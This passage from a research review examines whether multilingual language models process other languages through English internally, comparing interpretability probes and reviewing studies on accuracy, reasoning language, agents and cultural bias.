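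The 68% may be too high. A word counted even if it described something elsewhere in the image, and the captions mostly name visible things, so some words could fit by chance. Still, the difference suggests that the logit lens misses much of the resemblance between images and text. The lens also often returned unrelated Chinese tokens, which is another reason to be cautious about the total that Fan and colleagues report for sound.

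Much of the alignment seems to come from the language model. Patches from DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on images, also resembled fitting words, so the alignment didn't depend on an encoder trained with text. A simple linear adapter worked about as well as a more complex one. The adapter's training task also matters. In one combination, 72% of patches had a fitting word after the adapter was trained on captions, but only 38% did after it was trained on a spatial task.

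Image vectors also resembled words before the first layer, but they were often closest to the hidden states that text has in layers 8 to 16, not to the form that words have when they enter the model. A method that compares early image vectors with the vocabulary could therefore miss alignment that is already there. This could help explain why researchers disagree about where images and text align. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) cites some studies that found alignment only in the middle layers and others that found it early.

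The same finding limits what we can conclude from a two-dimensional map by Hinck and colleagues, where image vectors entering the language model formed a cluster separate from text in any language. The researchers compared these vectors with text embeddings at the input, so the vectors could still be close to the model's representations of English text, Chinese text or both several layers later.

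Krojer and colleagues' results can't settle this either, because they used only English captions, which meant every match had to be English. Translating the captions would turn their method into a test of language preference. Fewer than three million translations would be enough, since a random 1% of the stored hidden states worked nearly as well as all of them.

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) reports that models given several examples of a task encoded it in similar hidden states whether the examples were text or images. These states often decoded to words that summarized the task. Copying them from text examples into runs with images worked best in the middle layers. The model was preparing a text answer in both cases, which may explain some of the similarity.

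With speech, some of the lean toward English may come from the encoder instead. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) looked up the tokens closest to the adapters' output vectors, before the language model processes them. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, which both use a Whisper encoder, these tokens expressed the meaning of the speech in what the researchers call an "English-based interlingua". In Phi-4-Multimodal, which uses a different encoder, the tokens spelled out the sounds of the speech with English words.

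The researchers suspect the difference depends on whether the encoder's training also included translation. OpenAI trained Whisper both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English. Qwen2-Audio is built on one of Alibaba's language models, so replacing an English-dominant language model may not be enough to remove English from a speech-processing system.

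## Why different probes give different answers

Krojer and colleagues found fitting words for many more image patches with their own probe than with the logit lens. The choice of probe also affects which language researchers find inside a model. Bayazit and colleagues applied several probes to the same hidden states, and the language that came first often differed between probes. They tested up to 12 models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in up to 27 languages.

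### How each probe works

The logit lens and the tuned lens both turn a hidden state into a score for every token. If $h_j$ is the hidden state after layer $j$ and $U$ is the unembedding matrix, the scores are

$$z_j = U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_j h_j + b_j)$$

In the logit lens, $A_j$ and $b_j$ leave the hidden state unchanged. In the tuned lens, they are a matrix and a vector that researchers train separately for each layer, so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. If a middle layer stores information along different directions than the last layer does, this training corrects for the difference. Bayazit and colleagues trained their tuned lenses on web text split equally among 27 languages.

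Both lenses produce probabilities for tokens, which the researchers converted into probabilities for languages. On single-word prompts, they added up the probabilities of the tokens that could start the right word in each language, as Wendler and colleagues had done. For ordinary text, which has no single right word, they used the lens to generate a few more tokens and passed the result to GlotLID, a program that identifies languages. They either took the most probable token at each step or drew five continuations at random from the more probable tokens and averaged the results.

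The third probe doesn't use the vocabulary at all. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, proposed it because training fits the unembedding matrix only to hidden states from the last layer. Their probe is a Gaussian mixture, and it works as follows:

1. Run sentences in each language through the model and save the hidden states at one layer.
2. Compress the hidden states to fewer dimensions, keeping 98% of their variation.
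3. Describe the states from each language as a Gaussian, a cloud with a center $\mu_\ell$ and a spread $\Sigma_\ell$.
4. For any other hidden state $h$, calculate how well it fits each cloud, and turn the results into probabilities:

$$q(\ell) = \frac{N(h;\ \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'} N(h;\ \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

Here $N$ is the height of the Gaussian at $h$. The formula treats all languages as equally likely beforehand. Bayazit and colleagues fitted the Gaussians using at most 100 prompts per language.

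All of these probes divide 100% among a list of candidate languages, so they can't show that a hidden state belongs to no language. Even if a lens produces a meaningless string of tokens, the procedure still assigns it to those languages.

### Entropy, dominance, pivot rate and agreement

Bayazit and colleagues compared the probes with four measures. Suppose that for a French prompt, the logit lens gives 50% English, 30% French and 20% Spanish, while the mixture gives 60% French, 30% English and 10% Spanish. The measures would then come out as follows:

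| Measure | Definition | Logit lens | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $-\sum_\ell q(\ell)\log_2 q(\ell)$ | 1.49 bits | 1.30 bits |
| Dominance | Probability of the top language | 50% | 60% |
| Pivot | Is the top language different from the prompt's? | Yes, English | No |
| Agreement | Do both probes have the same top language? | No | No |

The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the answer in the third row is yes. The researchers also averaged agreement over prompts. Entropy here measures uncertainty about the language. Wendler and colleagues used it for uncertainty about the next token, so the two sets of entropy figures aren't comparable.

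Pivot rate and agreement depend only on the top language. If one probe gives 51% English and 49% French and another gives the reverse, they count as disagreeing completely. Low agreement is therefore more meaningful when both probes show high dominance.

The list of candidate languages matters too. With 21 languages instead of 9, dominance was generally lower and pivot rates were higher, because the probability was split among more languages. The subject of the text made little difference.

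### The logit lens finds the most English

English competed less strongly in Aya-23-8B than in Llama-2-7B on single-word translation prompts with no English in the source or target. It was weakest in Apertus-8B, an openly developed multilingual model. These results depend only on decoding. They may also slightly overstate how strongly English competed, because the researchers kept words whose English and target forms start with the same token, such as the pairs Wendler and colleagues had removed.

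For ordinary text, Bayazit and colleagues used 882 exam questions in ten non-English languages. They took hidden states from five consecutive positions starting at the middle of each question, so that all the probes examined the same part of the text.

The logit lens gave much more English here than on the single-word prompts. One reason may be that the single-word measure counts only one English word per prompt, whereas GlotLID can count any English continuation. The tuned lens and the mixture both gave more probability to the language of the question. The logit lens and the mixture differed especially clearly between the halfway point and the third quarter of the layers. The difference was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B, where the logit lens still gave a lot of English but the mixture already favored the language of the question.

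The mixture also gave very different results for different models. The scores in this table are average percentages of correct answers to exam questions in 44 groups of languages:

| Model | Exam score | Dominance in the mixture | Pivots in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7 | Falls early, then recovers | To English and other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8 | High in almost every layer | Few confident ones, on separate sentences |
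| Aya-23-8B | 40.1 | Falls early, then recovers | A temporary rise toward English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1 | Low until the late layers | Almost all to languages other than English |

Single-word decoding found less English in Aya-23 than in Llama-2, but the mixture also moved toward English in some of Aya-23's layers, so the probes don't differ simply in how much English they find.

Bayazit and colleagues interpret low dominance as a sign that hidden states from different languages have mixed. On this interpretation, languages stay separate in nearly every layer of OLMo-2, a mostly English model. However, they simplified the Gaussians by ignoring correlations between dimensions within a language. This can make the mixture overconfident, because it may count the same evidence several times. Since they used the same method for every model, this simplification is unlikely to explain the whole difference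 between OLMo-2 and Apertus.

The results for Llama-2 need more caution because its exam score was barely higher than the 26.2% of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The results may show what Llama-2's hidden states look like when it can't solve a problem, rather than which language it uses when it can.

### Three results for one hidden state

The earlier three-dimensional example can show how probes disagree even when all of them work as intended. The logit lens gave "flower" the highest score for the middle state $(0, 5, 10)$, and the z-axis had no effect on the scores. Suppose the model uses this axis to track the text's language, so that Chinese inputs cluster around $z = 10$ and English inputs around $z = -10$. The clusters are otherwise the same, each with a standard deviation of 5 along the z-axis.

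The mixture then compares how far the state is from each center:

$$\frac{P(\text{Chinese})}{P(\text{English})} = \exp\left(\frac{(10+10)^2 - (10-10)^2}{2 \times 5^2}\right) = e^8 \approx 2981$$

This makes Chinese more than 99.9% probable, although the logit lens favored English.

The tuned lens would also give Chinese, but for a different reason. Its training rewards any clue that helps to predict the final answer. In the example, the model ends at $(3, 4, 0)$ when it writes "花". Suppose that it ends at $(-3, 4, 0)$ when it writes "flower" in an English text. A single matrix can produce both final states from the middle ones:

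$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 5 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 5 \\ -10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 \\ 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix turns the hidden language signal into a preference for words of that language. These are the results for the Chinese input:

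| Probe | What it measures | Result for (0, 5, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Which word the state is closest to | 73% English |
| Tuned lens | Which word the model is likely to write | 97% Chinese |
| Gaussian mixture | Which language's inputs produce similar states | Over 99.9% Chinese |

No probe in the table shows that the state is neutral between English and Chinese output. The logit lens result comes from the English bias in the vocabulary, and the other two results come from the language signal on the z-axis.

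Wendler and colleagues worried that the tuned lens could hide an intermediate step. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on prompts requiring an unwritten intermediate step, the tuned lens did tend to "skip ahead" to the output.

The mixture can miss translation into English. Suppose the model converted Chinese nouns into English ones, so that Chinese inputs produced the state $(-3, 4, 10)$ and English inputs produced $(-3, 4, -10)$. The logit lens would give "flower" a probability of 99%. The mixture would still classify the Chinese inputs as Chinese, because the researchers would have fitted the Chinese cloud to those states. It would classify some of them as English only if the Chinese and English clouds overlapped, or if some Chinese inputs produced states more typical of English ones.

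The mixture's preference for the language of the question is weak evidence against an English pivot. It shows that the hidden states still contain traces of the input language, but a model could keep those traces while working with English words or with concepts closer to English.

### Is BLOOM thinking in Hindi?

Shani and Basirat used the mixture to test whether one language dominates the others in mGPT and a small version of BLOOM. They ran 100 sentences through each model in nine languages. For each language, they then calculated the average probability that tokens from other languages belonged to its cloud. They call this average the language's dominance, but it differs from the dominance that Bayazit and colleagues measured.

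In the middle layers, most languages, including English, had a dominance of around 10%. Shani and Basirat conclude that the models rely on shared representations rather than translation into one language. But neither model was trained mostly on English, so the result doesn't contradict the English found in Llama-2. The test also left out Russian, which was prominent in mGPT's training text along with English.

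The results for Hindi show that the mixture can be misleading. In BLOOM's middle layers, the mixture assigned 27% to 35% of the tokens in Arabic, English, Spanish, French, Indonesian and Portuguese to the Hindi cloud. It assigned at most 2.6% of the tokens in any language other than English to the English cloud, even though English made up about 30% of BLOOM's training text.

There is no obvious reason why BLOOM would process Portuguese in Hindi. Shani and Basirat suspect the cause is Hindi's punctuation, or the many tokens the model splits Hindi words into. The shape of the clouds could also matter, since a wide cloud tends to attract states that lie far from every center. The same problem might explain some of the pivots to other languages in Apertus.

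The tokens that the mixture assigned most confidently to another language were mostly punctuation marks and names. Between English and French, the nouns in this group were mainly loanwords such as "club" and related words such as "decade" and "décennie". Most other nouns stayed in their own language's cloud.

This result may be compatible with the seemingly opposite one that Schut and colleagues got with the logit lens, where nouns often appeared in English and grammatical words seldom did in two of their models. A French noun's hidden state can be typical of French and still be closer to the noun's English equivalent than to any other word in the vocabulary. The two studies also used different models.

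### How the results change during training

Bayazit and colleagues also applied the probes to ten saved versions of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B from different points in training. The earliest had been trained on about 210 billion tokens and the latest on about four trillion. To exclude small fluctuations, they counted a pivot only when a language other than the prompt's reached at least 60%.

In OLMo-2, the mixture already separated the languages clearly in the earliest version, and this hardly changed with training. The decoded language became clearer over the first 20% to 30% of training. Confident pivots were moderately common in the decoded text and slowly became more common, but the mixture showed few. Training on mostly English text may therefore have strengthened the English bias in decoding without making the hidden states of different languages more alike.

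In Apertus, both probes changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training. Dominance in the late layers then reached about 90%, but the probes still rarely had the same top language, and they agreed less often than in OLMo-2. With dominance this high, near-ties can't explain much of the disagreement in the late layers.

Two probes can give similar averages even when they disagree on individual prompts. The low agreement in Apertus is therefore compatible with the exam-question results, where the probes' averages were fairly similar, with little English and a lot of the question's own language. On those questions, the mixture sometimes gave one unrelated language more probability than the question's language, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that one probe found English where the other did not.

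Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, had little effect on the amount of English. Bayazit and colleagues had expected an increase, because instruction data is often less multilingual than the original training text. But the base and instruction-tuned versions differed much less than early and late versions of the same model did.

### Language information in every layer

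If the mixture can identify the input language in the middle layers, those layers must contain information specific to that language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested how much of this information there is in Llama-3.2-1B, a small 16-layer model. They averaged the hidden states of the tokens in a sentence, then compared the result with the average for each language.

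Martins and Dunn used 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. In the first, middle and last layers, 98% to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language. They conclude that language is a major organizing factor throughout the model, and that layers differ only in how strongly they express it.

This doesn't mean that the model processes each language separately. If a hidden state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, as in the averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues, then averaging thousands of French sentences would remove most differences in content and leave the part specific to French. A French sentence would then be closest to the French average even if it had the same concept part as its Spanish translation. Martins and Dunn accept that the middle layers may also contain shared concepts.

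They also trained a classifier to distinguish about 200 languages. Its average F-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, was highest in the first layer, at 0.91, and never fell below 0.88. Hidden states in the first layer still largely reflect the individual tokens, so the classifier may have recognized many languages by their words or scripts. For example, Thai, the only language in the test written in Thai script, had an almost perfect score in every layer.

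A smaller experiment avoids this problem by using sentences that are correct in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). The researchers put a clearly Portuguese, Spanish or French sentence before each one but left this added sentence out of the average, so the tokens they measured were always the same.

The added sentence moved the hidden states toward its own language, and it did so more in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. This is better evidence that the middle layers carry information about language, because the words themselves can't explain the change. Differences in the meaning of the added sentences might explain a little of it.

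Martins and Dunn also claim that the model tends to treat the ambiguous sentences as Spanish, but their figures give only mixed support for this. In layer 8, 77% of the sentences were closer to the Portuguese average than to the Spanish one. In the last layer, 68% were closest to French, although none of them could be French. Even among the clearly Portuguese examples, 97% were closest to French in that layer.

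The type of text may be the cause, since the averages came from parliamentary speeches and the ambiguous sentences came from news sites. A geometric probe that works on one kind of text may therefore mislabel another.

Searching for individual neurons can give yet another answer. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports that Aya-23's language-specific neurons were concentrated in the final layers when the input mixed two languages. Every layer could still contain language information, because a model can store it in a pattern across many neurons even if no single neuron responds to only one language.

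### Testing a probe by swapping words

Bayazit and colleagues can't say which of their probes is most accurate, because there is no independent way to know the language of a hidden state. A partial check would be to run the probes on the models from *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* that were trained without English. Any English a probe found there would be an error, except for words that English shares with French or German.

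They also didn't alter hidden states or test code, mathematics, very rare languages or larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* fills some of these gaps with experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that include a few prompts in other languages.

Its main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in a hidden state would affect the model's final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 text samples:

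$$J_j = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{j,\,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies a hidden state by $J_j$ and then decodes it as usual. It resembles the tuned lens, but its matrix comes from the effects of changing hidden states, whereas the tuned lens can use any correlation that helps predict the answer. The Jacobian lens mostly agreed with the logit lens in the last several layers, but in earlier layers it often found meaningful words where the logit lens did not.

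In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "小" ("small"). The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers alongside the correct answer, "大" ("big"). When the researchers swapped the components for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to "长" ("long"). They take this as a sign that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" in its middle layers.

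The experiment shows that a change made with English words can affect the model's Chinese answer, but it doesn't show that English words work better than French or Spanish ones. The vector for "big" may also overlap with the one for "大", in which case the swap would have changed the Chinese answer directly.

The researchers checked for a similar problem in English questions that required an intermediate step, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model must have used the concept before it had the answer. They describe no such check for the Chinese prompt. That prompt also differs because "big" is the English form of the answer itself, whereas "spider" is a separate step toward the answer, eight.

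Another experiment used eight short passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the middle layers, and the researchers replaced its component with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

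But after the swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. It must therefore hold information about the language in a form that the swap didn't change, and use that information when it writes. A probe can correctly find "Spanish" in a hidden state and still miss the information that makes the model write in Spanish.

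## Whether internal English affects accuracy and written reasoning

If a model's middle layers lean toward English, it may answer questions in other languages better, because it can reuse what it learned from English text. This could also do harm by carrying the assumptions of English-speaking cultures into other languages. Researchers have directly tested whether it improves answers, but the harm is still mostly conjecture.

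### Accuracy and consistency across languages

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to six Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The questions tested reading comprehension in 122 languages, exam knowledge in 15 and common sense in 10. At several layers, the researchers used the logit lens to compare the answer choices in the question's language with their English translations:

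$$\text{lean} = \log \frac{p(\text{choices in the question's language})}{p(\text{choices in English})}$$

The lean is positive when the hidden states are closer to the question's language and negative when they are closer to English. They then checked whether a language's lean predicted how consistent the model was, meaning how similarly it ranked the same answer choices in that language and in others. These are the correlations for the Qwen models:

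| Model | Reading | Exams | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

A negative correlation means the model was less consistent in languages whose hidden states leaned away from English. The correlations with accuracy were mostly negative too. Lim and colleagues conclude that models give worse and less consistent answers when they work in a separate space for each language instead of the shared one.

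The correlations don't establish this, because a shortage of training text in a language could cause both the weak answers and the lean. Tokenization might also contribute, because the researchers scored whole phrases piece by piece, as Zhong and colleagues did, and the later pieces of a word are often easy to guess. Languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces could therefore seem to lean further from English. The strongest correlations come from only ten languages, and the correlation over 122 languages disappears in the largest Qwen model.

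Lim and colleagues also measured knowledge transfer. If $F_a$ is the set of questions that a model answers correctly in language $a$, the transfer from $a$ to $b$ is

$$\text{transfer}(a \to b) = \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{|F_a|}$$

For Qwen 2.5 3B, transfer averaged 60% on the reading questions. But the model got 52% of these questions right overall, so transfer would have averaged 52% even if the model's successes in different languages were unrelated. Transfer therefore mostly reflects accuracy, which makes its correlation with the lean toward English less of an independent finding.

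The steering experiment is more informative. The researchers ran 50 questions through each model in English and in another language, and averaged the difference between the hidden states at the last token. When they added this vector to Gemma 2 2B while it answered new questions in the other language, it became more accurate and agreed more often with its own English answers. Subtracting the vector reduced both accuracy and agreement. The method helped larger models less, and in Qwen 2.5 32B greater consistency sometimes came with lower accuracy.

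This shows that small models can benefit from having their internal states shifted toward the ones English text produces. It doesn't show that the benefit comes from a shared space, since the vector contains every difference between processing a question in English and in, say, Swahili, including how accurately the model represents the question's meaning. A vector toward Spanish or Chinese would have been a useful comparison.

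The larger models generally leaned more toward the question's language and were still more accurate than the small ones, so a lean away from English is not harmful in itself. *LinguaMap* reports the opposite lean for a large model, Qwen-3-32B, in which English stayed ahead until layer 55. The two studies used different models and different measurements. *LinguaMap* let the hidden states decode to any word, while Lim and colleagues scored answer choices that the prompt had already listed in the question's language, so the model could have been preparing to copy them.

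### Does a model need to stick to one latent language?

Ozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?*, tested whether models do best when their latent language stays the same from layer to layer. They gave Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 translation tasks and questions about geography and culture, such as who the prime minister of Japan is. To disturb the latent language, they added long passages about Japanese, Chinese or English-speaking culture to the prompt, filling 20% to 100% of the maximum length.

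Their consistency score uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $P_{l,v}$ is the logit lens probability of language $v$ at layer $l$, and $\mathrm{KL}_{l,l+1}$ is the divergence between the decoded predictions of two neighboring layers, then

$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_l \mathrm{KL}_{l,l+1}\,(P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})}{\sum_l (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})}$$

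The sums include only the steps after which a language other than $v$ leads. The model's score is the lowest of the three languages' scores, and a low score is supposed to mean a stable latent language.

If stability helped, accuracy should have fallen as the score rose. These are the results for English questions with English passages, as the passages grew from 20% to 100% of the maximum length:

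| Model | Score | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-jp-3 | 0.10 to 0.13 | 22% to 17% | −0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 33% to 32% | −0.25 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.02 to 0.02 | 29% to 12% | +0.98 |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't always need a consistent latent language to perform well, because it can adapt to the target language near the final layers. Their data are weak evidence for or against this. Each correlation comes from only five points, and Gemma's near-perfect one depends on differences too small to appear in the rounded scores. Longer passages could also have lowered accuracy and raised the score independently, which would explain LLM-jp-3's result. Qwen2.5 answered almost none of the Japanese and Chinese questions correctly, so those questions couldn't test the hypothesis.

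The score is also questionable. Because it is a weighted average, a model that changes language once can get the same score as one that changes ten times. It mostly measures how much the decoded prediction changes between layers, whatever the language.

### Right answers in the wrong language

A model can also become more accurate while answering less often in the question's language. *LinguaMap* tested Qwen-3-32B on exam questions in six languages. When the instructions were in the same language as the question, the model got 52% right and answered in that language 45% of the time. With English instructions, accuracy rose to 61%, but the model answered in the question's language only 8% of the time.

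The researchers then retrained only the last two layers, using exam questions with written reasoning in the question's language. When they tested the model on other subjects, still with English instructions, the share of answers in the right language rose from 8% to over 99%. Accuracy also rose, from 61% to 74%, perhaps because the training examples also taught the model to write out its reasoning. Retraining a random selection of layers instead reduced accuracy to about 2%. Retraining the last layers is therefore enough to correct the output language, which agrees with the patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues.

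### Making a model think in the user's language

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and users can check it only if they can read it. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six such models in eleven languages. When they only asked the models to think in a particular language, the models often used another. The largest, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, wrote in English 97% of the time when given French competition problems and told to think in French. When the problems and the instruction were in Japanese, it wrote mostly in Chinese.

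A second method worked much better. The researchers started the chain of thought themselves with a sentence such as "By request, I will start thinking in French", translated into French, and let the model continue. These are the results for the same model, averaged over the eleven languages:

| Problems | In the requested language: instruction only | With opening sentence | Correct: instruction only | With opening sentence |
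|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 46% | 98% | 26% | 17% |
| Graduate-level science | 42% | 97% | 40% | 33% |
| School maths | 94% | 99% | 70% | 72% |

Forcing the language reduced accuracy on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. Poor translations can't explain the drop, because the model received the same questions both times. Qi and colleagues also trained a smaller model on 100 or 250 reasoning examples in each of three languages. The smaller model then used those languages more reliably but still lost accuracy.

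The obvious explanation is that these models learned to write long solutions mainly in English and Chinese, the two languages they fell back on. The loss of accuracy is also consistent with a concept space that leans toward English, but a model with entirely language-neutral concepts could still reason badly in a language in which it had rarely written proofs.

Developers have tried to close this gap by rewarding models for reasoning that resembles their English reasoning. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, examined whether that resemblance is really what makes a solution succeed. They collected maths solutions from four models in ten languages, keeping only those written in the language of the question, and measured 16 features of each. For every feature, they estimated how much the chance of a correct answer changed between solutions with a low value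 and those with a high one:

$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \hat{P}(\text{correct} \mid +1\text{ s.d.}) - \hat{P}(\text{correct} \mid -1\text{ s.d.})$$

Here "s.d." is the feature's standard deviation within a language. Similarity to the English solution was associated with higher accuracy, as were most other features, but some associations reversed between languages. On school problems, for example, more self-checking was associated with better results in English and worse results in Swahili and Telugu. A model may self-check more when it has trouble with a question, so self-checking may not be the cause of the worse results in Telugu.

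The researchers then generated 32 solutions to each problem and used one feature at a time to choose among them. On competition problems, choosing the solution most similar in meaning to the English one did not improve accuracy significantly over choosing at random. Choosing the one with the largest share of steps that led directly to the answer improved accuracy by up to 10%. The researchers had selected the features using the same problems, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

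In half of the Telugu examples, the model translated the problem into English in its written reasoning to clarify ambiguous terms, and accuracy was 2 points higher in those examples. GPT-3 gained much more when Google Translate converted its Telugu questions into English.

### Agents that translate first

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps and calls tools such as a search engine or calculator. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, investigated whether agents take the same steps when they get the same task in another language. They ran eight models on tasks in 41 languages and recorded which tools the models called, although the tools didn't actually run. Even in the same language, a model doesn't always repeat its own steps, so the researchers divided the agreement between languages by the agreement between two runs in one language:

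$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{agreement across languages}}{\text{agreement within a language}}$$

The four main models kept 71% to 73% when they always chose the most probable next token. They used translation more than any other tool in all five public benchmarks, and about 99% of the characters in their written thoughts were basic Latin, even when the task was in Hindi or Tamil. The researchers interpret these thoughts as English plans, but the character count doesn't prove this, since Hindi can also be written in Latin letters. The setup's English labels and a tool named "Translate" also encouraged English.

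To test whether translation mattered, the researchers took the tool away. At first, this seemed to make the agents agree more across languages. But without the tool the agents took fewer steps, and short sequences tend to look alike. The researchers therefore compared sequences of similar length, matching them in two directions:

| Model | Tasks that started with translation | Change before matching | After matching, first direction | Second direction |
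|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 84% | +0.062 | −0.023 | +0.066 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 81% | +0.055 | −0.051 | +0.012 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | +0.023 | −0.043 | −0.035 |
| Sarvam-M | 43% | +0.020 | +0.002 | +0.006 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that removing translation lowers agreement in the three models that use it most. But in these averages, both directions show a loss only for Gemma. For the other two, the conclusion depends on individual benchmarks. Both directions show a loss on four of the six benchmarks for each of the three models, and on one for Sarvam. Six coin tosses often give four or more heads, so the evidence for any one model is weak, though all three are less likely to reach four by chance.

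A second test did the opposite and required models to translate tasks in other languages before doing them. The researchers expected this to help most in models that seldom translated, and they wrote down their predictions for two of the models before running them. As they had predicted, agreement rose on five of the six benchmarks for Sarvam and Gemma, three for Llama and two for Qwen3. But more agreement doesn't necessarily mean better answers. Among the models that followed the required format, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was only 0.38, and the relationship was negative in a quarter of cases.

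Finally, Mukherjee and colleagues told Gemma and Sarvam to write their thoughts in the language of the task. On tasks in languages with a non-Latin script, Gemma used one in 0.79% of runs and Sarvam in 0.08%. The researchers tried only this one added instruction, which is too little to support their conclusion that prompting can't switch off the use of English. On hard problems, Qi and colleagues also had little success with instructions, but the opening sentence they supplied usually worked, and nobody has shown that it would fail on these agents.

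### Written English and internal English

Mukherjee and colleagues describe the translation step as the behavioral counterpart of the English that Wendler and colleagues found in hidden states. Both could result from training on English text, but neither is evidence for the other.

The retraining experiment in *LinguaMap* shows why. The researchers retrained only the last two layers, so the middle-layer hidden states for a given prompt could not change. Their similarity across languages therefore couldn't change either, although *LinguaMap* presents this as a finding. Yet the model went from mostly ignoring the question's language to almost always responding in it. The same middle-layer states can therefore lead to a response in English or in Japanese, so the language of the response doesn't show which language those states are closest to.

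For the same reason, researchers can't reliably predict the language of a model's output from its hidden states alone. Llama-3 can continue a Chinese article in Chinese while its middle layers decode to English.

Written reasoning affects later hidden states because the model takes its own earlier text as input. Once a model has written a page of English about a Thai problem, its hidden states may decode to English only because the preceding text is in English. To learn how the model represents the Thai question, researchers would have to measure the hidden states before the first English word or force the model to write in Thai.

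Some of the reasoning may also never appear in writing. Ki and colleagues found that almost none of their features predicted success on English school problems, and they suggest that the models often solve these internally and write the steps afterward. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models could already give correct answers when their written reasoning was cut off early. However, Ki and colleagues didn't examine hidden states.

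For a direct comparison, researchers could make a model solve the same problem in English and in French and compare its hidden states at matching steps. Copying an intermediate result from one run into the other would then show whether the two solutions use it interchangeably.

### From English-leaning concepts to cultural bias

Two research teams suggest, without having tested it, that going through English internally could bias a model. Wendler and colleagues give this as one reason to study latent languages. They write that such a model might pick up English vocabulary, grammar and metaphors, and perhaps even English ways of expressing emotion or thinking about time. Schut and colleagues suggest that an English-centric space "may lead" models toward Western-centric biases.

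Models often favor Western or English-speaking cultures. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B overwhelmingly defaulted to English-speaking cultures when a prompt didn't specify one. But training text that contains more about Christmas than about Diwali could produce this default even if the model's concepts were no closer to English words than to Hindi ones.

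*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models adapted to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic. Llama-3.3-70B also recognized Western names and other entities better than Arab ones when it worked in Arabic, and this gap was much smaller in English. Weak Arabic is a more natural explanation for this than a lean toward English, because asking in English shouldn't reduce the cultural bias if internal English were its main cause.

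Other results suggest that the language of a question affects which knowledge a model can retrieve. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) tested about 80 models across 13 regions and separated cultural knowledge from general language skill. Suppose a model scores 20 points lower in Korean than in English on neutral questions, but only 5 points lower on questions about Korea. Asking in Korean then gives the model a 15-point advantage in retrieving Korean knowledge, but its weaker general skill in Korean hides this. The study found this kind of advantage in nearly all settings. A model that translated every question into plain English before retrieving any knowledge shouldn't show this advantage.

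Written reasoning may follow a similar pattern. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites earlier work in which forcing models to reason in the question's language lowered accuracy on hard reasoning tasks but improved it on questions that depend on culture.

The measures of bias also have problems. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found Western-leaning survey answers even in models developed for Chinese or Arabic, and attributes the pattern more to the survey than to the training data. The survey had only ten questions, all in English. Naming a culture in the prompt can also change the result. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave more locally appropriate but also more stereotyped answers when an English prompt named the culture than when the question was merely in the local language.

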